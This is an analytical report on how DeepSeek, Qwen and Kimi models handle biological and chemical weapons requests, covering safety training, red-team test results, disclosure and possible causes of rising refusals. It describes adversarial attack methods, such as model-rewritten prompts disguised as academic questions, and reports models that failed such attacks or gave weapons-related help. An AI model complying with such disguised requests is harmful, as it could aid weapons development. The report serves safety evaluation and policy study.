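Moonshot AI describes both safety training and a safety test in its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). The training began with prompts that people wrote about common risks, such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One language model then repeatedly rewrote these prompts to draw out unsafe answers, a second responded, and a third judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Some of the rewritten prompts imitated academic discussion, which is relevant to biology because many dangerous biological requests look like research questions. But Moonshot AI doesn't say whether any of the original prompts concerned biology or chemistry.

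Biological and chemical weapons do appear in the test. Moonshot AI used a program called Promptfoo to generate harmful requests, and people helped review the answers. "Chemical&Biological Weapons" is one of 11 categories in a group called "Criminal", which also includes cybercrime, illegal drugs and copyright violations. Moonshot AI gives results only for the whole group. These are the shares of responses that passed as safe, in percent:

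| Model | Plain requests | Average over four attack methods | Most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 100 | 71.6 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 99.6 | 58.5 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.5 | 55.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.2 | 77.3 | 53.0 |

Only one result for biological and chemical weapons can be worked out from these figures. K2 passed on every plain request in the group, so it must have passed on all those about these weapons. There were at most six such requests for any one attack, because Moonshot AI generated three prompts per category for each method, in one or two languages.

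The results under attack don't show how safely the models respond to prompts about biology. The percentages suggest that each attack used 66 prompts across the group. If so, K2 failed on 29 of them under the most effective attack, and those 29 could include anywhere from none to all six of the prompts about biological and chemical weapons.

K2's perfect score on Promptfoo's plain requests is consistent with the low refusal rate of its successor K2.5 in BioTIER, because Promptfoo's plain requests were probably more openly malicious than BioTIER's. V4 Pro showed a similar contrast between blunt and technical requests. A developer that relied on a test like Moonshot AI's could sincerely believe that its model handled biological weapons well.

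Both developers' tests were fairly favorable to Qwen, a competitor they had no interest in flattering. In Moonshot AI's test, Qwen3-235B had the highest average score under attack. In DeepSeek's internal test, Qwen2.5-72B gave unsafe answers to 14.5 percent of the questions about illegal behavior, compared with 17.3 percent for V3 and 28.9 percent for R1 without the filter. But Moonshot AI switched off Qwen3's reasoning in its ability tests and may have done the same in its safety test. Switching off reasoning made Qwen3-32B refuse more often in the Shanghai tests.

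### Kimi K2.5 and later

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives much less information about safety. It describes later training on example answers, reasoning, images and the use of software tools, but no safety stage. K2.5 was trained partly with reward models that scored its answers on qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and level of detail, and the report does not list safety among its examples of these qualities. None of the dozens of benchmarks in the main results tests whether the model declines harmful requests. One involves security, but it measures how well K2.5 can find weaknesses in software.

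K2.5 may still have had safety training. Moonshot AI trained it on example answers, following the procedure it had used for K2, and took some of those answers from K2 and K2 Thinking. If the examples included refusals, K2.5 would have learned to refuse some requests. K2.5 was apparently built on a version of K2 from late in the first phase of training, before K2's safety training began, so it couldn't have inherited that safety training directly.

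The evidence that the model learned to refuse is better for K3. In Agarwal's audit, the official weights refused most of a general set of unsafe requests when run on another host without Moonshot AI's filter, so those refusals must have come from the model or from something that host added.

In October 2026, the press reported that Kimi had curbed its help with cyberattacks. It is unclear whether this change also applied to biological requests. A developer can add training examples or filter rules for hacking alone, so better refusals of hacking requests would not be evidence of better refusals of biological ones.

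### What the safety indexes cover

The Future of Life Institute's indexes compare what companies disclose. Its late-2025 index lists biological and chemical risk testing as "Not Mentioned" for both R1 and Qwen3-Max. The entry covers tests of dangerous ability, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. The safety report in the revised R1 paper tests how R1 responds to harmful requests, not its knowledge of dangerous biology, so it doesn't supply the missing information.

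Some US companies disclosed far more. OpenAI described several biological tests of GPT-5, including four by SecureBio. xAI, the maker of Grok, disclosed less but reported using WMDP, BioLP-Bench and the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Shanghai AI Laboratory has run WMDP and BioLP-Bench on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the Chinese developers could publish such scores with little effort. US companies also left gaps. Meta mentioned weapons tests of Llama 4 without giving details, and Anthropic did no chemical risk evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

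The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies but not Moonshot AI. DeepSeek's overall grade fell from D to F, and Alibaba's stayed at D−. Both received an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside testing. Neither answered the institute's survey, though Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did. Neither has published a safety framework, a document setting out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

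The index covers evidence collected until 3 June 2026, after the first release of V4 and the launch of Qwen3.7-Max. It credits Alibaba with a two-layer approach. The Qwen team works on the model, and Alibaba's security team adds a second layer. That description fits safety training and a provider filter, but it doesn't show what either layer does about biology.

These grades are a poor measure of safety training. Seven experts assigned them from public material and survey answers, so a company that trains its models carefully but publishes nothing could get the same grade as one that does no training. DeepSeek's grade fell in the same half-year that BioTIER found V4 Pro refused about four times as many dangerous prompts as V3.1. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so part of the fall may be unrelated to the models' behavior.

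### No disclosure or no training?

The developers disclose so little that the models' behavior is often the only evidence of their safety training. That evidence can mislead even when a model is run without a filter, because the model may refuse requests that its developer never deliberately trained it to refuse. DeepSeek says the web pages it used to train V3's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them. It could have picked up some refusals in the same way.

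The rise from V3.1 to V4 Pro in BioTIER is large enough that some change in training probably caused it. The rise could come from safety training specific to biology, from broader safety training, or as a side effect of different training data. DeepSeek could settle this by publishing V4 Pro's refusal rates on the same biological prompts before and after its safety training.

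## Did outside criticism prompt the changes?

Outside criticism probably had little to do with the rise in biological refusals, although the evidence is limited for all three developers. Scientific referees got DeepSeek to publish more about R1's safety in a paper, but this did not change any model. The first large rise in DeepSeek's biological refusals on identical prompts came with V4 Pro, almost 15 months after the first criticism of R1. Qwen's refusals rose by nearly as much, even though hardly anyone had criticized Qwen on this subject.

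### What would count as evidence

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI do not appear to have said that criticism led them to add safety training for biological or chemical requests. Such a statement would be the most direct evidence. Their silence is only weak evidence that criticism had no effect, because Chinese companies have reasons not to discuss the subject. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, link the authorities' caution to companies' habit of keeping information about AI risks confidential.

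Foreign criticism is especially awkward for Chinese companies to acknowledge. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, accused some countries of producing false test reports to smear other countries' models. A Chinese company that publicly thanked a US laboratory for exposing a weakness would be endorsing the kind of report its regulator had just attacked. A company might still fix the weakness without acknowledging the criticism.

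Timing is a second kind of evidence. A change soon after a specific criticism suggests a response, particularly if both concern the same subject. A shared subject matters more than the date, because these companies release models so often that a new version soon follows almost any criticism.

The third kind is a comparison with models that weren't criticized. Criticism is a good explanation if only the criticized models improved, but if both groups improved together, the cause is more likely something that affected both.

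### The safety material in DeepSeek's *Nature* paper

The long safety report in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 is the most likely example of a response to outsiders. DeepSeek submitted the paper on 14 February, nine days after Anthropic's chief executive commented on R1 and biological weapons. Eight referees then reviewed it over several rounds, according to *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025).

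The safety report's benchmark results date from April, after that submission. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek clarified technical details, including some about the model's safety, in response to the referees' comments. The dates fit this account, so peer review probably led the company to disclose more.

It is much less clear that the earlier public criticism played any part. A referee could have asked about safety just because the first version of the paper contained little about it. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that without public information about how companies build these systems, it is very hard to judge whether they pose risks. That is a general argument for openness, with no mention of weapons. DeepSeek's exchanges with the referees were published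 with the paper, so readers can check whether anyone cited the complaints by Anthropic or Cisco.

The safety report also looks more like a response to a general request than an answer to Anthropic. It gives no separate result for biological or chemical weapons, the subject of Anthropic's complaint. A company trying to rebut that complaint would have had an obvious reason to include one.

The referees could not change R1, because the safety training described in the paper took place before the January release and the released weights stayed the same. Peer review could only have influenced later models, and the next ones show little sign of it. V3.1 came last in BioTIER, and V3.2 refused almost none of the plainly harmful requests in RefusalBench.

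It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's openness continued. When V3.2 came out, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before the release. DeepSeek may have tested the model without publishing anything about it, as it reportedly did with internal tests for severe risks. Chang and Hsiao trace the report of those tests to unnamed sources in the South China Morning Post.

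Zhu Xiaohu, who founded the Center for Safe AGI in Shanghai, predicted that the *Nature* paper would become a template for other companies, according to *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed*. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2.5, four months later, did not follow that template on safety.

### How quickly DeepSeek changed its political answers

DeepSeek's treatment of political questions shows what a fast change looks like. The nonprofit SpeechMap.ai put 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China to several Chinese models, in Chinese, English and Finnish. A language model then sorted each reply as complete, evasive or an outright refusal. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, reports these results for the questions in Chinese:

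| Release | Date | Complete answers (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 26 (52%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 15 (30%) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 1 (2%) |

A drop from 15 complete answers to one on the same 50 questions would almost never happen by chance. Most of the new replies were evasions, often repeating official slogans. They would not count as refusals in a narrow sense, but they withheld the substance just as effectively. A provider filter normally blocks or retracts an answer rather than writing a different one, so the model probably learned these replies in training.

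The change also varied by language. In English, R1-0528 remained fairly open on the same questions, slightly more so than the original R1, though it repeated some territorial claims in both languages.

China Media Project attributes the change to DeepSeek's new standing with the government. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release and took part in a symposium with President Xi Jinping in mid-February. By the end of that month, a monitoring service had counted 72 local governments adapting DeepSeek's model for public services. V3-0324, released in March, was already more evasive than the original V3. The explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from the sequence of events, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

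DeepSeek changed how a model handled a chosen subject within about four months, whatever its motive. It could probably have increased biological refusals in the same period if it had considered them just as urgent.

The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, because the political task is easier. The sensitive subjects are well known, and a Chinese developer loses little by being too cautious about them. In biology, a developer has to separate dangerous requests from legitimate research on the same organisms, and refusing too broadly would annoy scientists. That difficulty excuses errors on dual-use questions, but not V3.2's answers to the plainly harmful requests in RefusalBench.

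### Could R1-0528 or V4 Pro be a response?

R1-0528 is the DeepSeek release whose date best fits a response to the early criticism. It came out four months after the complaints about R1 and was stricter than V3-0324 in the Shanghai tests. Without results for the January R1, however, it isn't certain that R1-0528 was stricter than the model it replaced.

If R1-0528 was stricter, the political retraining might have made it more cautious in general. That probably doesn't fully explain it, because the model did not become more guarded in English even on political subjects. Separate safety training on harmful requests would be a better explanation, and criticism could have prompted that training. Yet whatever DeepSeek did in May apparently didn't carry over to V3.1 three months later. If DeepSeek had made biological safeguards a priority, it would probably have kept them in its next main model.

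V4 Pro's improvement on the BioTIER prompts is well established, but it came so long after the criticism of R1 that it was unlikely to be a direct response. Later criticism fits the dates better. CAISI criticized R1-0528's weak resistance to jailbreaks in September 2025, and the complaint about V3.2's missing safety tests came that December. V4 was the next major release after both. Neither criticism was about biology, so they could explain a general effort to improve safety but not one aimed at weapons.

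DeepSeek added its newest safeguard, an optional API check, in November 2026, 21 months after the first complaints about R1 and two months after new official guidance on AI safety. The case that criticism changed how DeepSeek's models respond to biological requests is therefore weak, even before considering other explanations. It is weaker still for chemical requests, because no published test compares V4 Pro with its predecessors on them.

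### Kimi and Qwen

The best match between a criticism and a later change involves Kimi, but it concerns cybersecurity. According to a headline in AI Safety in China, Kimi curbed its help with cyberattacks in October 2026, about three months after the UK and US government institutes had found that K3 would attempt them.

Even this doesn't prove that criticism prompted the change, because Moonshot AI could have had other reasons to make its model look more responsible. In July the US government had also accused the company of copying a competitor's model, and in the autumn China and the United States were discussing AI safety at the highest level. If criticism did prompt the change, its effect seems to have been narrow. The September report that researchers had got bioweapons advice from Kimi criticized the model just as directly, but no comparable announcement about biology seems to have followed.

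The rise in Kimi's biological refusals from K2.5 to K2.6 is harder to connect with criticism. The two releases were only 12 weeks apart, so an outside evaluation of K2.5 would have had to appear, reach Moonshot AI and influence training within that time. The rise was also small. The case that criticism prompted it is therefore weak, and there was no measured change in chemistry.

Qwen has the weakest case. Alibaba had little specific foreign criticism to answer, yet Qwen3.5 was clearly stricter than Qwen3 in BioTIER.

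Chinese evaluators are a more plausible influence on Alibaba. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI both published findings on biological and chemical refusals in the second half of 2025, before Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026. Alibaba could act on a Chinese report without appearing to give in to a foreign rival. But no public evidence shows that the Qwen team used either report.

### Did the criticized models improve more than the others?

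The BioTIER results allow a rough version of this comparison. Between V3.1 and V4 Pro, the share of dangerous prompts that DeepSeek's models refused rose by about 14 percentage points. Between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, it rose by about 11 points over a similar period. If Qwen shows what would have happened to DeepSeek without the criticism, then the effect of the criticism is the difference:

14 − 11 = 3 percentage points

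With 398 prompts, the margin of error on this difference could be as large as 7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. DeepSeek also started from a much lower rate, which left it more room to improve.

The calculation assumes that criticism of DeepSeek had no effect on Alibaba, which is doubtful. Alibaba may have tightened Qwen to avoid similar press coverage, in which case the 3-point figure would be too low. The releases also differed in their reasoning settings, which can shift refusals by more than 3 points.

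Refusal rates in BioTIER also rose at Google and OpenAI, though, and by even more than at DeepSeek. Since biological refusals were increasing at several companies across the US and China, the increase at DeepSeek needs no explanation specific to DeepSeek. The companies may all have responded to the same worry as their models grew more capable.

### Chinese rules, standards and promises

Chinese policy could have affected all three developers at once, which would fit the pattern better than criticism of one of them. But little of the policy that applied before the 2026 releases required anything about biological or chemical weapons.

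*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes public safety commitments that Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, made in December 2024, before the outside criticism. The commitments resembled those of Western companies. DeepSeek released R1 a month later with weak refusals, but the model was probably almost finished when the commitments were made, so they had little time to affect it. V3.1 and V3.2 did no better, even though DeepSeek had more than enough time to apply the commitments to them.

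China's regulator has not rushed to issue new binding rules on AI since its rules on generative AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the country's first national standards on AI security focus on current harms rather than the severe dangers of future models. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law later in 2025 added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

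The regulator has instead worked through guidance. Under its direction, the standards committee TC260 has published a safety governance framework every year since 2024, with version 2.0 released in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) explains that the framework isn't binding but may preview later standards and rules. According to the article, version 2.0 covers catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version and includes a warning about new ethical risks as biological information becomes easier to obtain.

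Such guidance can still influence companies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick when supervising companies. He added that companies that voluntarily follow it gain credibility with users.

Of the two recent frameworks, only version 2.0 could have contributed to the rise in refusals. It came out after DeepSeek V3.1 and the Qwen3 model in BioTIER, and before Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, months after all of these models, and the regulator's warning about biology on 1 September was also too late. Any effect of either on how models handle biological requests would appear in releases that nobody has yet tested on the same prompts.

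TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't repair every copy. This weakness matters for all three families. The framework also calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks. A regulator that took the warning seriously might look beyond refusal rates, since better safety training doesn't help much if a user can undo it.

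### Political content or catastrophic misuse?

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity or biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's releases fit that view well. Its political answers became far more restrictive within months, in R1-0528, while its biological safeguards were still poor in V3.1 and V3.2.

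CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, similarly wrote in a November 2025 report that foreign evaluations emphasize severe risks and malicious intent, whereas Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, which summarizes the report, calls it surprising that the report does not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks, because CAICT's president had earlier stressed their importance. It also shows that CAICT's grading of 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu models tested coding, including malware, and did not cover biology or chemistry.

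Others see growing official concern about these weapons. In November 2025, a government white paper on arms control described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believes this was the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that combination, but says the wording may simply have been meant to advertise a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog. The white paper's section on biology doesn't mention AI.

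Scientists and scholars in China have been more explicit. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warned in an academic essay that models stripped of their safeguards could make bioterrorism easier. At a meeting in London in April 2026, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang joined foreign colleagues in a statement that named the spread of biological misuse as a shared threat, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). V4 Pro came out five days after the meeting ended, so the statement can't have influenced it.

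Government statements on biology are still vague. The regulator warned in September 2026 that AI lowers the barrier to entry in biology and genetics and could lead to research that breaks ethical limits. This could refer to weapons, but it could equally refer to something like gene editing of embryos. Two weeks later, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry how China assesses the risk that AI could help someone make biological weapons. Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026) reports that the spokesman said China takes all kinds of AI risk seriously and pointed to the new framework, without mentioning biological weapons.

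Webster is right about what the rules have required so far, and the others are right that officials and scientists now discuss biological and chemical risks more often. The requirements explain releases up to mid-2026 better than the discussion does. Official concern may have encouraged developers a little, but a company would have faced no clear penalty for ignoring it, while it would have been in serious trouble if its model had criticized the Communist Party.

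### Refusals copied from US models

A model can also become stricter without its developer deciding to make it safer. This can happen through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If some of those answers are refusals, the new model may learn to refuse similar requests. If a Chinese developer trained its model on answers from US models, a rise in refusals could come from the US companies' safety work.

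Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Tunstall told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' replication attempts suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without copying. R1 refused so little that it is a poor example of a model inheriting caution from OpenAI's models, whether or not it was trained on their outputs.

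More recently, US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's cyber results support the accusation. K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly on advanced software attacks. Anthropic's filters block requests for such attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of them.

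That argument concerns missing skills, not inherited refusals. K3 attempted the cyber tasks and often failed, rather than declining them. If the same happened in biology, K3 would know less about dangerous subjects but might be just as willing to discuss them. A developer that collects another model's answers also has good reason to discard the refusals, since they contain nothing useful. K3 is also newer than any Kimi model in BioTIER, so the allegation isn't directly relevant to the rise from K2.5 to K2.6.

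It is more plausible that refusals picked up by accident from AI-written web pages explain part of the changes. As these pages multiply, they could slightly increase refusals at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI at the same time. A tester could check this by giving the same dangerous requests to successive published base models, which haven't yet had safety training. Nobody seems to have done this for biology.

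### Customers

Customer demand could explain some changes better than criticism or regulation. DeepSeek said R1-0528 would be important for building specialized industry models in China, and China Media Project takes this as a sign that DeepSeek expected more government and private clients. These clients may want a model that won't embarrass them by, for example, explaining how to make a poison.

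Scientific customers, by contrast, want models that don't refuse harmless tasks. A laboratory that uses a model for protein design loses time with each such refusal, and because the weights are open, it can easily switch to a more permissive version. This commercial pressure would favor the pattern in BioTIER, where newer releases refused more dangerous requests but almost no harmless ones. It would also discourage developers from refusing many more requests, because many dangerous requests in biology resemble ordinary research. Without evidence of what customers asked for, though, this explanation is no better documented than the idea that Alibaba reacted to a Chinese safety report.
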